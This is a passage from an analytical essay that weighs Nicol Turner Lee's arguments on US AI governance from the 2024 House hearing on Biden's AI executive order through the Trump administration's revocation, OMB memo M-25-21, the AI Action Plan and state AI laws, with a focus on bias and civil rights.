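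Turner Lee answered that the order was "preparation" rather than overreach. It followed the Blueprint, the NIST framework and the companies' voluntary commitments, and she described the process behind it as long and participatory. She argued that other countries would set the rules if the United States did not prepare. Mace asked whether a president could use the same justification to demand sensitive data from any emerging industry. Turner Lee replied that Biden had invoked the act "in absence of congressional action" and that the problem would go away if Congress legislated.

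This explains why Biden used the Defense Production Act, but it doesn't show that the act allowed what he did. Congress's later failure to pass AI bills did not expand the president's powers under a 1950 statute. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, accepted that Congress had been slow but said that this gave the president no right to legislate in its place. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, made a constitutional version of Turner Lee's argument, that a branch of government which fails to act creates a vacuum for the others to fill. Justice Robert Jackson gave this view some support in his well-known opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), where he accepted that congressional inertia can sometimes invite a president to act. But Jackson was writing about a president's independent powers, and Biden had cited a statute for the reporting rule.

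She could have given a better legal answer. Chilson himself identified section 705 of the act as the most likely basis for the rule, and wrote that the government commonly uses it for assessments of the industrial base, which are a way of gathering information. Yet when Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the act had ever been used to extract information rather than encourage production, Thierer and Chilson could not name an earlier case. A defender of the order could have pressed them on the assessments. Chilson's written testimony contains a possible reply, that the assessments help the government decide where to expand production and that Biden had no such plan for AI. The question was close, and no court seems to have settled it before the order was revoked.

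Turner Lee pointed out that the dispute concerned only part of the order. She told Timmons that the act applied to "specific aspects" of it, and told Burchett that the civil rights work needed only transparency and disclosure, not the act. Chilson largely agreed about the government's own systems. He wrote that the order's legal and policy basis was strongest there, and gave the section on AI in criminal justice as an example. A court could therefore have struck down the reporting rule and left section 7 and the OMB memo in place.

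Some of her other answers were less careful. Mace pointed out that hackers had broken into the commerce secretary's email account and asked whether the department could keep companies' secrets from China. Turner Lee said yes and gave no reason. Her Brookings colleague John Villasenor had called the order's use of the act "problematic" and warned that a record of who held the most powerful models, and where the computing clusters were, would amount to a target list for foreign adversaries. Mace quoted him in her opening statement. Turner Lee also agreed that the government should be the arbiter of disinformation, alongside industry and civil society, although Biden's order had not given the government that role.

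The witnesses also disagreed about innovation. Chilson predicted that companies would keep their models small to avoid reporting, or move abroad. Turner Lee thought that clear baselines would give companies more certainty. Neither offered much evidence, and Chilson himself said that when the order came out, people generally understood that no existing model was large enough to trigger the rule.

### Whether the order did enough about bias

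Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Turner Lee whether the order's steps were "sufficient to address biases in AI that can lead to discriminatory outcomes". Turner Lee replied, "I wholeheartedly agree", and praised the administration for openly writing equity into the order.

This is hard to reconcile with what she had written less than five months earlier. The order still gave victims no recourse and could not make a private company reveal how its system treated different groups. OMB had since published its draft, but that concerned the agencies, which by her own account were not the main worry. She also cited a January progress report from the White House as evidence that agencies were meeting their targets, but meeting a deadline for guidance doesn't answer the questions she had asked.

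The setting probably explains some of it. She was the only witness defending the order, and Pressley's question was friendly. Her other answers that morning were closer to her earlier position. She had just told Pressley that people do not know which factors go into decisions about their credit or housing, and she told Connolly that the country had been slow to reevaluate its civil rights framework. When asked next what Congress could strengthen, she named limits on facial recognition and a data privacy law. Her articles and interviews from late 2023 are therefore a better guide to her view than this one reply. She seems to have thought the order was about as much as a president could do alone, which is easier to defend than the claim she agreed to.

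### Federal law and the state patchwork

Turner Lee told the subcommittee that if Congress did not act, the states and China would. She preferred federal legislation to "a patchwork of state laws and local provisions". In January, she and Malamud had reported that state lawmakers introduced over 440 percent more AI bills in 2023 than in 2022, and argued that differing rules would create uncertainty for companies and consumers.

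Thierer disliked the patchwork too, and mentioned that the leading law on AI in hiring came from a single city, New York. He wanted Congress to override state and local AI laws that conflicted with one another. Turner Lee did not ask for that at the hearing. She wanted federal protections, and on deepfakes in elections she said that state and federal efforts could complement each other. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who considered the order authoritarian, suggested leaving AI to the states and letting them experiment. Thierer answered that it would depend on the rules.

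## The 2025 revocation and the policies that replaced it

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. He canceled it and a long list of other Biden policies in a single order, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025). Turner Lee had warned in 2023 that a new president could weaken the order, but she does not seem to have published anything on the revocation itself. Her main comments on what replaced it begin six months later, with the AI Action Plan.

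### The administration's case

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made America's "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim. Work done under Biden therefore did not lapse automatically. Trump also gave OMB 60 days to revise M-24-10, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

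The administration's argument was partly economic. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House accused Biden of "onerous and unnecessary government control" that would stifle private innovation and threaten the country's lead. That February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Trump also wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The White House presented this approach as a return to his first term, when he had signed the first executive order on AI and issued the first guidance on agencies' use of it.

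The fact sheet names no requirement that had held a company back. Even Neil Chilson, a critic of the order, had accepted that probably no existing model was large enough to trigger its reporting rule at first. The economic argument is more convincing as a warning about later regulation, as Adam Thierer framed it in 2024.

### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

On April 3, 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline, OMB director Russell Vought replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). He told agencies to adopt AI faster while "maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

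Much of the earlier system survived. The strictest rules now apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect such things as a person's civil rights or access to housing, credit or employment. Vought listed 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. He gave agencies a year to adopt the minimum practices, after which they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

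| Practice | What Biden's order suggested | What M-25-21 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check its quality | Describe its quality and, when applicable, what it contains about protected groups |
| Discrimination | Assess and reduce disparate impacts and algorithmic discrimination | Assess potential effects on civil rights and describe any planned remedy for harms such as "unlawful discrimination" |
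| Notice | Tell people that AI is in use | No general duty to tell the person affected |
| Public involvement | Consult the public | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
| Monitoring | Monitor after launch | Monitor after launch, including for possible violations of civil rights law |
| Remedy | Give people human review and a remedy | Give people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |

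Agencies must also test each system before launch, train the people who operate it, and have someone who did not help develop it review the impact assessment. A chief AI officer can waive a practice on the same grounds as before, and the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver. Small pilot programs are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them. Intelligence agencies are exempt altogether, but federal police are covered. Vought's list includes facial recognition, crime forecasts and risk scores for bail and sentencing, which are among the uses that worried Turner Lee when she criticized the Blueprint's treatment of law enforcement.

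Suppose the borrower from the lending example applies to a federal loan program that uses the zip-code model. The agency must still presume that the model is high-impact, and she should still be able to ask a person to look at her case. But the agency no longer has to tell her that a model was involved. To find out, she would have to know about the agency's annual list of its AI systems and search it. The 15-point gap in approval rates is "unlawful discrimination" only if disparate impact is unlawful, and twenty days after the memo Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact liability low priority. An agency could probably notice the gap, leave it uncorrected and still comply with M-25-21.

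The memo kept as much as it did partly because Congress had required something like it. Vought cited an order from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020, which requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. This supports Turner Lee's argument for legislation, because Trump could discard what rested on Biden's order alone but could not relieve OMB of a duty set by statute.

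Turner Lee does not discuss M-25-21 in her July 2025 article or her written testimony that September. The omission matters because the memo is the best evidence that the administration kept some civil rights safeguards and the clearest record of which ones it dropped.

### "Virtually impossible"

The administration released its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. Trump signed three executive orders on AI the same day. One promotes exports of American AI, and another promotes the construction of data centers. The third, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", instructs agencies to buy "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral" large language models, according to Cooper, Klapper and colleagues (2025) in *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders*. According to Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize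 AI*, the third order counts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) among the "ideological dogmas" that government suppliers must avoid, and Trump called Biden's focus on equity "toxic".

Turner Lee responded the following week in Brookings' collection of short pieces, *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025). The heading of her piece calls the attempt to free AI of ideology "virtually impossible". She argued that models learn from online information that reflects historical and social biases, and that their developers' values influence the design. Models for sectors such as health and finance also rely on differences between consumers to determine eligibility. She added that "objective truth", which the administration wanted AI to pursue, means different things to different people and communities.

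Turner Lee's points about data and developers are sound, and they show that nobody can build a model from a neutral starting point. Her point about eligibility is weaker, because a lender that distinguishes between applicants by income is not expressing an ideology, and her own 2019 definition of bias allowed for relevant differences between groups. In addition, the "woke AI" order is about language models rather than underwriting software.

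The argument also applies to removing bias, which she supports, and this is a harder problem for her. If developers always bring values to a model, they also do so when they decide which disparities to correct and how far. She and her co-authors accepted something close to this in 2019, when they wrote that choosing between measures of fairness takes human judgment. She can avoid the problem by giving up neutrality as the goal and comparing models with each other. In the lending example, the model with rent records more than halved the gap with almost no increase in defaults. That is an improvement by the standards of disparate-impact law, even without an unbiased model to compare it with.

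The administration can respond in the same way, however, by saying that it never expected perfect neutrality and only wants suppliers to remove deliberate political slants. A model can be more or less slanted even if none is neutral, so the claim that neutrality is impossible does little to settle the dispute. The two sides mainly disagree about which distortions deserve correction and who decides. Turner Lee has the better position on credit, housing and jobs, because Congress has named the protected groups and courts have spent decades working out what counts as justification. No comparable body of law defines what makes a chatbot's answer "woke".

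Her colleagues Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier drew a different conclusion from the same premise. In the Brookings collection, they called AI without ideological bias a "laudable goal" and argued that reaching it means first admitting that decades of discrimination are built into the training data. This is probably the more effective reply, since it holds the administration to its own standard. Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on the Blueprint, argued that companies have to decide what their models may say and that government should not make those decisions for them, whether by prohibiting content or requiring it. Her objection would apply even if neutrality were possible, but it is weaker against an order about what the government itself buys.

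Instead of "sanitized" training data, Turner Lee wanted the government to fund "more robust and inclusive datasets" and research on finding and reducing bias. In later testimony, she cited research suggesting that AI may be more likely to misdiagnose Black patients when the training data contain too few of them. More inclusive data should help with that problem, but they do not remove the record of past discrimination. In the lending example, the lender's files already include both groups, so a larger sample would only make the estimate of the gap more precise. Developers would also still have to decide which kind of error matters most.

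In a second contribution to the collection, Turner Lee and Judy Wang criticized the plan for not mentioning the use of copyrighted material in AI training. Trump had said in his speech that paying for all of it was "not doable". They thought small creators without the money to sue would lose the most. Her two pieces are compatible, but together they imply that inclusive datasets would be expensive.

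### Her predictions about NIST and the FTC

Turner Lee also wrote that under the new policy NIST's risk mitigation efforts "will be eliminated". She may have meant only NIST's work on bias, since she had just described Biden's attempts to "weed out bias and discrimination". Either way, the statement is too strong. By her own account, the plan called for removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from existing frameworks, which could remain in place without them.

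The plan also gave NIST new work. Stephanie Pell, another contributor to the collection, listed it among the agencies expected to lead efforts such as evaluating the security risks of the most advanced models. NIST is still reviewing its AI Risk Management Framework. It is not yet clear whether the new version will keep fairness as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, so Turner Lee's worry about this is reasonable. After large-scale dismissals of federal workers, Pell was not sure that agencies had enough staff to carry out the plan.

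Turner Lee's prediction about the FTC has held up better. She expected the administration to scale back the commission's "jurisdiction" to establish companies' liability. That is the wrong word, since Congress sets the FTC's jurisdiction and a White House plan can't change it. But the FTC can decline to use powers it still has, as it later did with disparate-impact claims.

### The testimony of September 2025

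On September 17, 2025, Turner Lee returned to the House subcommittee where she had defended Biden's order, still chaired by Nancy Mace. Her written testimony was milder than her July article. She acknowledged that both administrations recognized the importance of safe and trustworthy AI. She mentioned the plan's support for AI skills, apprenticeships and faster permits for data centers, and called it "a starting line" for combining regulation with innovation.

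She also tried to argue from the administration's own premises. In the plan, the administration identifies distrust as an obstacle to AI adoption, and she replied that people will not trust these systems without strong consumer protection. She offered no evidence that protection increases adoption, but it was a sensible argument to put to a Republican majority that wanted businesses to use more AI.

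Her treatment of the workforce is less consistent. She wrote that the plan fails to mention how the country will attract foreign talent or train its own, but three pages later she credited it with workforce and apprenticeship programs. Her complaint about foreign talent is stronger. Her Brookings colleague Mark Muro had found the same gap in July, and she discussed it alongside revoked visas and more than $1 billion in research cuts. She thought the cuts would also make it harder to design systems that work for everyone, since models often perform worse on non-English text.

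Her most detailed example of harm is a screening tool that a local government used to assess reports of child neglect. It disproportionately flagged Black families for mandatory investigation, and social workers disagreed with its risk ratings a third of the time. This suggests that staff did not simply defer to the software, a danger she calls automation bias. The disagreement rate doesn't establish how often the social workers were right or whether their corrections reduced the disparity. The example also shows how little the White House documents cover, because neither M-24-10 nor M-25-21 applies to a local government running its own child welfare service.

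Turner Lee told the subcommittee that existing statutes make it "explicitly unlawful" for AI to deny people opportunities regardless of who they are, where they live and their abilities. This overstates the protection, because where someone lives is not a protected trait. An applicant rejected because of her zip code would often have to rely on a disparate-impact claim. The administration was trying to end that kind of liability, but Turner Lee's written testimony does not mention the April 2025 order against it.

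She did tell Congress that consumers were at risk from challenges to the independence of the agencies that enforce these laws and from the "recent defunding" of some of their operations. The source she cited for the defunding is about the CFPB. She asked for enough money and expertise for both the CFPB and the FTC. She also noted that the FTC was still active, having opened an inquiry into AI companion chatbots on September 11. Within a year, though, both agencies had abandoned disparate-impact claims under the laws they enforce. More money would not have prevented that, because the agencies had changed their view of the law or their priorities.

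### From the patchwork to the states as laboratories

As federal agencies pulled back, Turner Lee placed more hope in the states. She reported that all 50 had introduced AI legislation in 2025 and that 38 had together enacted more than 100 measures. More than 40 attorneys general from both parties had told AI companies they would use existing law against the exploitation of children through chatbots. Her two examples of enforcement, also bipartisan, were the Massachusetts settlement with a student lender over automated underwriting and a Texas settlement over deceptive claims about AI used in hospitals.

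That summer, the Senate had removed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Turner Lee wrote that a pause would have been disastrous. She also objected to the Action Plan's suggestion that AI funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations". She argued that nobody could tell which laws that meant, and that the uncertainty might discourage states from passing any.

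In 2024 Turner Lee had preferred federal legislation to a "patchwork" of state and local laws, but in 2025 she called the states "laboratories of democracy". This was a change of emphasis, since she had not asked Congress to override state laws in 2024 and still wanted "some level of national governance", including a federal privacy law, in 2025. The alternative she was comparing state laws with had changed from a federal statute she hoped would protect people to a moratorium that would have put little in place of those laws.

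Even so, she did not answer her own earlier objection that differing state rules create uncertainty, and by September 2025 there were many more such rules. Someone like Thierer could fairly ask why the differences had stopped being a problem. She might reasonably answer that uneven protection is better than none, but she would be conceding that the differences place a real burden on companies.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California, which had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, was hardest hit. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on what federal agencies, courts and Congress do next. *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* (Frazier, 2025) argues that the order targets disparate-impact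 liability and relies on a distorted reading of federal law to do so. A state law that imposes such liability may be the best remedy left for a borrower seeking a private personal loan.

The discouragement Turner Lee feared has not stopped states from regulating AI. Six months after the order, they were "increasingly" doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Some legislators may still have dropped or softened bills to avoid a conflict with the federal government, and a count of new laws would not include those cases.

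### Her work in 2026

It is unclear whether Turner Lee has commented on the December order or on the June 2026 order on voluntary review of AI models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes two executive actions from around that time as "voluntary, security-focused, adoption-first". Her criticism of the Blueprint suggests she would doubt a voluntary scheme, but that is only an inference.

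Turner Lee also addressed related subjects in 2026. In June she discussed Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, on protecting the human person in the age of AI, in Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* (2026). In August Brookings published an article in which Chayce Canty and Turner Lee argue that cutting considerations of race from the Digital Equity Act, a law on internet access, undermines the act's aim. The article returns to the digital divide, the subject she worked on at the start of her career, and to the dispute over whether federal policy may consider race. In November she talked with Vilas Dhar about how to create and fund an inclusive AI future in the Brookings podcast *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026).
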